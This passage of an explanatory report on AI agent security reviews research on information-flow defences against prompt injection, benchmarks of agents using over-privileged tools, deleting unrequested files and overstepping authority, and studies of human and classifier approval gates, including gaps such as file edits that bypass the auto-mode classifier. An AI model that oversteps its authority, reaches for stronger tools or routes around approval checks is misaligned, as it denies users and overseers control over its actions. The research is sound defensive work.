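1. When a tool returns data, Fides compares its labels with those of the planner's context. It stores any stricter part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
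2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it.
3. The planner can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
4. The planner can open a variable and read it. If the data is untrusted, the whole context becomes untrusted from then on.
5. Before each tool call, deterministic code checks the labels of the context and the arguments.

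The checks use two basic policies. An action with consequences requires a trusted decision and, in some policies, trusted arguments. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. These policies can be combined so that both must be met or, for messages, so that either is enough. If a trusted decision alone is enough, the assistant can send private data to a new recipient, on the assumption that the user wanted this.

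Fides can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to pay only if the supplier's email is an invoice and not a receipt. The planner can request a yes-or-no answer and open only that. One bit is too small to contain an instruction or an account number, so a policy may allow a payment based on it. But a deceptive email can still change the answer from "no" to "yes". Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their evaluation because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so their results don't show how well it works.

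### Security and task success

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21. These attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. When policy checks were added, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues excluded all three after inspecting them, leaving none. Across all the agents they tested, they excluded cases where a check had blocked the harmful call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only the wording of some text.

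The zero also reflects the labeling, which marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company that deploys an agent has no such list of future attacks, and a field it wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection.

The checks made the agents less useful even when nobody attacked them:

| Tasks completed without attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
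| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. A stronger model, o1, raised Fides' success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

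Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 28 of 40 office tasks but only 6 of 16 banking tasks. In 22 of the unfinished tasks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. A better planning model might fix these failures. In 17 others, both refused the plan on security grounds. The test didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the model would have completed without CaMeL.

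### Counting approvals as well

Comparing protected and unprotected agents on task success alone may be unfair. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that many real agents ask a person for approval before any action with consequences. Earlier tests required the protected agent to finish alone but let the unprotected agent act as if someone had approved everything. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure how many tasks an agent completes without needing any approval.

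They also built Prudentia, an extension of Fides that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. With the model o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with no approval was:

| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
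| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for Fides. However, it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. WASP suits Prudentia's design unusually well because the agent can do both of the benchmark's legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, without reading anything that other users wrote.

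### The price in tokens

Fides costs much more to run than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) ran both on 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, with five attempts per task. CaMeL cost $5.40 and Fides cost $76.07. Fides processed about 52 million input tokens, compared with 3 million for CaMeL, probably because it calls its planner at every step while CaMeL plans once.

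Low token use per success can also mean that an agent completes only the easy tasks. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found that a CaMeL agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna used about a fifth as many tokens per success as an ordinary agent. But the CaMeL agent succeeded on only a few of the tasks, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

### False facts and release rules

Information-flow control can prevent an email from determining who gets paid, but it doesn't check whether the email is true. If the supplier bills Maria for goods that never arrived, the assistant may still pay the bill, using the account number from her address book. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A policy could also require the contents of outgoing messages to be trusted, but then the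 agent couldn't send any summary of untrusted mail.

Outsiders can also influence data that counts as trusted. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if any transaction looks suspicious. Fides hid the transactions' descriptions, which strangers can write, but showed the amounts, which the sender also chooses. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without breaking any policy.

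Some attacks are outside the design. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so a malicious tool description can still mislead the planner. Costa and colleagues leave open what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls. If Maria's assistant pays early only when her balance is high, the supplier can infer from an early payment that it is, without receiving any labelled data.

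Someone also has to decide when a label may change. *Endorsement* turns untrusted data into trusted data, and *declassification* lets more people read it. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email before the planner opens it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if Maria endorses a fraudulent invoice, everything in the email becomes trusted, including the thief's account number.

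Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation. Even Maria's short confirmation to the supplier might include the transaction number from the bank's reply, which only she may read. A rule that checks only who may read the information would block the message, so her firm needs a rule that allows a transaction number but not, say, her balance.

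The address book needs rules of this kind too. If the assistant saves contact details from incoming mail and the firm trusts everything in the address book, a thief's account number that arrives by email this month will count as trusted next month. To prevent this, the address book has to store a trust label with each entry, and someone has to check a new account number, perhaps by phoning the supplier, before its label changes to trusted.

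## Do agents stay within their authority when nobody is attacking them?

Labels on data and the Rule of Two guard against anyone trying to mislead the agent. But an agent can also exceed its authority when the email it reads contains nothing misleading and every tool works as described.

Suppose Maria's assistant can pay the supplier with `pay`, which the bank limits to 500 euros, or through a browser logged in to her whole account. If `pay` times out and the assistant uses the browser instead, it has used a stronger permission than the errand needs, which is *over-privilege*. Now suppose Maria asks only whether the invoice is correct, and the assistant checks it and then pays it. Although the payment goes to the right account and is within the limit, the assistant has *overstepped* by doing something that was technically possible but that she hadn't authorised.

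Maria can prevent the over-privilege by taking away the browser login. Overstepping is harder to block, because the bank never sees what she asked for.

### Reaching for the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures over-privilege with the ToolPrivBench benchmark. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent one request and six tools. Three are ordinary, and the other three do the same job with more power, for example by using administrator access or skipping a validation step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone.

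An agent's choice of a tool h counts as over-privileged if

**some tool t in U has p(t) < p(h)**

Here p is a tool's privilege level, and U is the set of sufficient tools the agent hasn't ruled out. The benchmark treats an ordinary tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a harmless temporary error, such as a busy server, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools work immediately. In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B called the normal enrolment tool and got an error message with advice to retry. Instead, it called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student without checking any constraints. The student had met the prerequisites, but the same call would also have enrolled a student who hadn't.

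Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The errors caused much of this. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Parkinson and colleagues used the same scenarios to test privilege labels, and also ran three small models with the errors removed. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the errors and in 70.4% with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors make an agent doubt whether the weaker tools can do the job, though they haven't tested this explanation.

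The rule for ruling out tools hides many cases. If an agent tries all three ordinary tools once, gets three errors and then uses a stronger tool, the benchmark doesn't count this as over-privilege, although repeating any of the three calls would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too:

| Model | Too early, Yang and colleagues | Too early, Parkinson and colleagues | At any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
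|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

Kimi K2.5 eventually used a stronger tool in almost nine out of ten scenarios, though it looks fairly restrained by the official measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has low rates partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Stopping is a safe response to an outage, but a single retry would have completed the task.

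The two results for Llama-3.1-8B differ widely. In the second study, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. The studies ran the models with different software and tool orders, so one of these percentages may depend as much on the test setup as on the model.

Real agents also rarely have six interchangeable tools, and real outages don't always end by the second attempt. FORTIS, another benchmark from 2026, instead tests whether an agent picks the least powerful sufficient "skill" (a package of instructions for one kind of work) and then stays within the authority assigned to it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that FORTIS found substantial over-privilege in ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The problem got worse when requests were incomplete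 or emphasised convenience. Over-privilege therefore isn't only a result of ToolPrivBench's scripted errors.

### Deleting the wrong file

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents exceed their authority during ordinary programming tasks. In the main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like junk but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding agents deleted it, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. A test that checks only whether the junk is gone would pass all of these runs.

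Qu and colleagues' benchmark contains 500 scenarios. An action counts as overeager if the request didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it changed something or read a sensitive location such as a folder of login keys. They ran cautious, moderate and overeager scripts through each candidate scenario, and kept the scenario only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided.

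The choice of coding agent mattered more than the choice of model. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of overeager runs was 27.7% in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its practice of asking before it continues, whereas the other three had permissive settings. Asking didn't obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and the others between 69.9% and 73.5%. However, the OpenHands figures for overeager runs exclude runs that timed out.

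Some of these rates may be too high. A person relabelled 50 runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every overeager one, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were harmless. All the false alarms came from one of the 24 scenario types.

### Overstepping without doing damage

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that the agent has already deleted some. They were only promotions, so a safety test that looks for harm would pass this agent. The paper's benchmark, AuthorizationBench, would count the deletion as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions.

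Each task in the benchmark has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases of overstepping and varied them to produce 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. The agent can always finish without overstepping, and no access control blocks the unauthorised actions. The researchers ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

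The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion was not a sign that an agent had stayed within its authority. In one unfinished run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

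OpenHands did very well in Qu and colleagues' test, but here it was no better than the other two harnesses. All three had average rates between 18.1% and 19.7%, so its earlier advantage may have come from its settings or the type of task.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built their tasks from cases in which an agent had overstepped, and each task puts the agent under some pressure to do it again, so everyday errands might produce a much lower rate. The benchmark can also miss overstepping, since it counts only the actions listed for each task. Its tasks have a five-minute limit, and longer errands give an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted.

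The pressure to overstep usually comes from ordinary circumstances, such as a polite reminder to Maria's assistant that the invoice is overdue. In other tasks, it comes from a malicious instruction of the kind used in prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection, so a defence that only looks for attacks would miss a lot of overstepping. But the comparison doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous than ordinary pressure, because the benchmark used a limited set of injections and a determined attacker would keep trying new ones.

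The agents were also not much more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm. In 91 further pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause such harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

### More capable models and GPT-6.1 Astra

More reasoning didn't consistently help. The overall rate in AuthorizationBench was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For individual combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

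Being good at the tasks didn't keep agents within their authority either. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of them, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but it had the highest rates of completing a task while overstepping its authority. Capability may do more to prevent over-privilege, since some of the smallest models had the worst results on ToolPrivBench.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The article gives no failure rate to compare with the benchmarks, and the failures could be anything from unrequested edits to break-ins like those OpenAI's agents committed in July. But it suggests that a newer model from a leading developer can still have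 this problem, and that OpenAI considered it serious enough to hold back a product.

### Who decides what the user meant

Every rate of overstepping depends on someone's judgement about what the user wanted. Some users who ask an agent which emails to delete would be pleased if it went ahead and deleted the promotional ones. AuthorizationBench bases its boundary on the original case, in which someone objected to what the agent did, but another user might not have objected.

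Zhang and colleagues had two people review 35 of their 286 tasks, and the reviewers considered nearly all of them well designed. A person also labelled 100 runs for whether the agent had overstepped, and agreed with the language model judge on 97 of them. This shows that the judge can recognise an action listed as overstepping, but not that most users would want that action on the list.

People can also disagree about how powerful a tool is. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool's privilege level as read, write or administer. An independent rater gave the same label to 82% of a sample of 150 tools. Most disagreements were about whether a tool only wrote data or had administrative power.

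Telling an agent what the user has agreed to probably helps it stay within scope, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Removing it raised the share of overeager runs from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, the effect on GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points. Stating the scope also makes delegation less convenient, because Maria has to think of the boundary before the assistant reaches it.

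### Instructions and labels

A general instruction in the system prompt takes less effort than spelling out the scope of every request. Yang and colleagues' version tells the agent to use the tool with the fewest permissions, avoid elevated privileges unless absolutely necessary, and retry at the same privilege level after an error. Parkinson and colleagues compared this instruction with their privilege labels, and with both together. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without ever using a stronger tool:

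| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction works better than the labels here, probably because it tells the agent what to do after an error. The labels show only which tool is more powerful. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither the instruction nor the labels, it tried one ordinary tool and then switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before making the same switch. With both, it retried the first call, and the retry succeeded. Even with both, it used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of all scenarios.

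Adding both aids reduced the share of tasks completed by any means by about 5 percentage points on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The instruction alone raised that share by 12 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which retried more often instead of stopping.

The test conditions were ideal for the labels, because their costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from stronger ones. Even when 30% of the costs were random, the labels kept most of their effect on two small models. Labels can therefore still help when some are wrong, but an agent may also follow a false one, so they have to come from a source that an attacker can't edit.

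### Asking the user first

An agent that isn't sure whether its user wants an invoice paid can ask. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of exceeding authority were still 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

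This doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also had an unusually firm idea of what she wanted and refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed. A real user might be unavailable or agree to something she later regrets.

Models asked questions in anywhere from 8.3% of runs, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 45.6%, for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent that asked about one step could still overstep in another. For example, Maria's assistant might ask which invoice she means and then pay it without asking whether she wants it paid.

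### Training for least privilege

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach an agent to limit the privileges it uses. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In Ministral-8B, another small model, over-privilege fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so there is no reason for refusal training to change how a model handles it.

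Yang and colleagues therefore trained models specifically for least privilege. The models first learned from worked examples that compared the tools' permissions. They then practised in simulated scenarios and received a reward for each run, with small adjustments for length and efficiency:

| What the agent did | Basic reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tried every ordinary tool before using a stronger one | 0.3 |
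| Used a stronger tool earlier than that | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

This training reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privilege from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost about 3 points on a tool-selection test. However, the reward has the same weakness as the benchmark, because an agent can still earn some reward by trying each ordinary tool once and then switching to a stronger one. In both training and testing, ordinary tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, so some of the improvement may come from learning that pattern.

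Tu and Tu used tasks in which the agent ran real commands and MCP tools inside a test environment. They scored each run on six scales, such as how much it changed, whether it read secrets and how widely its effects spread. The excess on each scale was

**excess = max(authority used − authority required, 0)**

An agent is therefore not penalized for using the authority a task needs. After training on 1,500 tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 98.5% of test runs without excess authority, up from 64.4%. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks, as the share of runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell only from 4.6% to 0.8%. Tu and Tu report results from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of test tasks, the other two reached about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the best.

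The new behaviour didn't carry over well to other tests. On ToolPrivBench, the trained model's over-privilege rate was 45.0%, compared with 45.2% before training. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding the least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%, compared with 41.2% for the original model with the same instruction. Training can make the instruction more effective, but so far the agent seems to need practice on the kind of situation it will face.

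### The price of enforced limits

Enforcing limits outside the model takes away the agent's choice of whether to obey them, but it can also stop the agent from finishing its work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agent had no administrator rights, could reach only approved internet addresses, and could write only to a few folders.

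All twelve combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. Seven of the tasks had become impossible because the policy forbade something they required. On the remaining 82, success rates fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

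An operator can partly predict these losses. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, the agents' average success barely changed. On 32 other tasks, where the agents had to find another way, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could likewise run its own routine scripts under a new policy before giving the work to an agent.

The agents seldom gave up when the policy blocked them. Only 2.7% of restricted runs stopped early, compared with 2.4% of unrestricted runs. Restricted runs more often timed out or ended in a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code.

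These workarounds used routes the policy left open, so they weren't violations. But an agent that keeps looking for another route may also find a flaw in the boundary, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test how well their restrictions would withstand an agent looking for flaws.

They also didn't tell the agents that a policy existed. A blocked connection looked like any other network failure, and trying another route is often the right response to a failure. The bank could instead tell Maria's assistant that a payment is over its limit and that only Maria can raise the limit. The assistant would then have a reason to go back to her rather than try the browser.

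## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

If the bank tells Maria's assistant that only she can raise the payment limit, the assistant has to ask for her approval. Her answer protects her only if she notices when the request is wrong, and people often don't.

### What approval is for

Maria's judgement is useful where the other limits aren't enough. The task may need something her grant doesn't cover, as when the supplier changes banks and its new account isn't on file. An action, such as a transfer or an email, may be impossible to undo. Her request may also leave her intention unclear, as when she asks only whether the invoice is correct.

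Asking a person to approve an action wastes time when a rule already determines whether to allow it. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends only the remaining actions to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

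### What the yes has to cover

If the assistant asks "May I pay the supplier?" and Maria agrees, she hasn't approved any particular account or amount. A usable request would show her these details:

| Detail | Maria's payment |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | `invoice-assistant`, acting for Maria |
| Action | One bank transfer |
| Target | DE89370400440532013000, the supplier's account in her address book |
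| Amount | 480.00 euros |
| Purpose | Invoice 1142 |
| Expiry | After one use, or at 13:00 |

Ordinary software should run this screen, as with AP2's trusted surface. It should take the details from the `pay` call itself, because the model might describe the call wrongly. If anything changes before the payment goes out, the software should ask for approval again.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026, working draft) proposes a credential that ties an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. But an action can match the credential exactly and still do something the person didn't intend to approve. In one example, a developer approves the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which records changes in a project's history. The project has a script that runs before every commit and adds all changed files, so the agent runs exactly the approved command but also commits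 a file that the developer never meant to include. Checking the credential can't detect this, because none of the details it records has changed.

The assistant must not be able to give the approval itself. If Maria confirms payments by clicking a button in a browser that the assistant controls, a misled assistant can click it too. Confirming in the bank's phone app avoids this, as long as the assistant can't operate her phone. Settings files need similar protection. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file that would turn on auto mode, its automatic substitute for approval, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

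A refusal should also cover more than one call. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

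Anthropic also ran a controlled test, which gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*Approval fatigue* would produce this decline, as people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. But fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a developer with something to lose.

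People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who answered prompts one at a time approved 40.3% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. But each of them saw seven such actions, which gave them reason to expect trouble, and with only 18 actions in total they had little time to get tired. Real coding sessions have far more prompts, and far fewer of them are for bad actions.

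The approval prompt may also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

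### A second model as the approver

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in early 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

1. Actions that only read, and those covered by the user's narrow rules, go ahead. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
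2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model, called the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, it considers the case again with more careful reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

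The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly.

A classifier built this way lacks some context. For Maria's errand, it would receive her request and the call to `pay`, but not the email or the address-book entry, so it couldn't determine whether the account number came from the email or the address book.

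### Anthropic's own tests

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that the paid testers had been shown, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, and both missed the other 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

Those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic had published results for 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.

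In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user's words as broader consent than they were. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice again in August.

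Anthropic is assessing its own product here, and it benefits commercially when agents run for longer. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison wasn't controlled, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

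Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

A pilot with Apollo Research tested the classifier harder by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting.

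### Why an independent test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request made the user's aim clear but often left the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk unclear. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, and the system also contains jobs with similar names that the agent must leave alone.

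Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Unsafe ones allowed | Safe ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits show a gap in the design. The classifier might block a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job from the project file `jobs.json` without any check. Agents did this when they couldn't find the usual command. The test environment kept its jobs and services in project files, so the gap looks larger there than it would in a project that contains only source code.

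File edits explain only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate for the other three types of task combined was still 64%.

The choice of cases probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so its sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. They say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, and neither figure gives a general miss rate for everyday use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in April.

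Auto mode improved the outcome of these tasks only slightly. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. Auto mode seems weakest at working out which of several similar targets the user meant, and asking the user would help most in those cases.

### Approving effects instead of commands

A person or model that reads only a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a project's build instructions can make it delete the source code and its history.

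The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment with no network access. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and sends a short report to a separate model. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 safe versions with the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe tasks, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter approver would not have solved the problem, because the request and command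 looked the same in both versions.

They also compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Both used a classifier model from OpenAI and an agent model from another company, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's classifier.

Caper can't rehearse a bank transfer, and a tool that detects the rehearsal could behave well until the real run. Maria's bank could still show her the effect of a payment, such as "480 euros to an account you have never paid, leaving 29,520 euros". Some effects appear only when several actions are combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes a screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. If the assistant has already sent the supplier 240 euros twice,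 the screen would show that a third payment of 240 brings the total to 720 euros.

### Fewer questions

Maria could approve a plan instead of each step. The assistant might propose to pay invoice 1142 to the account on file, up to 500 euros, and then send a confirmation. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans more closely. But they may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate is only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous one. Software also has to turn the approved plan into a grant, or the agent can depart from the plan after Maria agrees.

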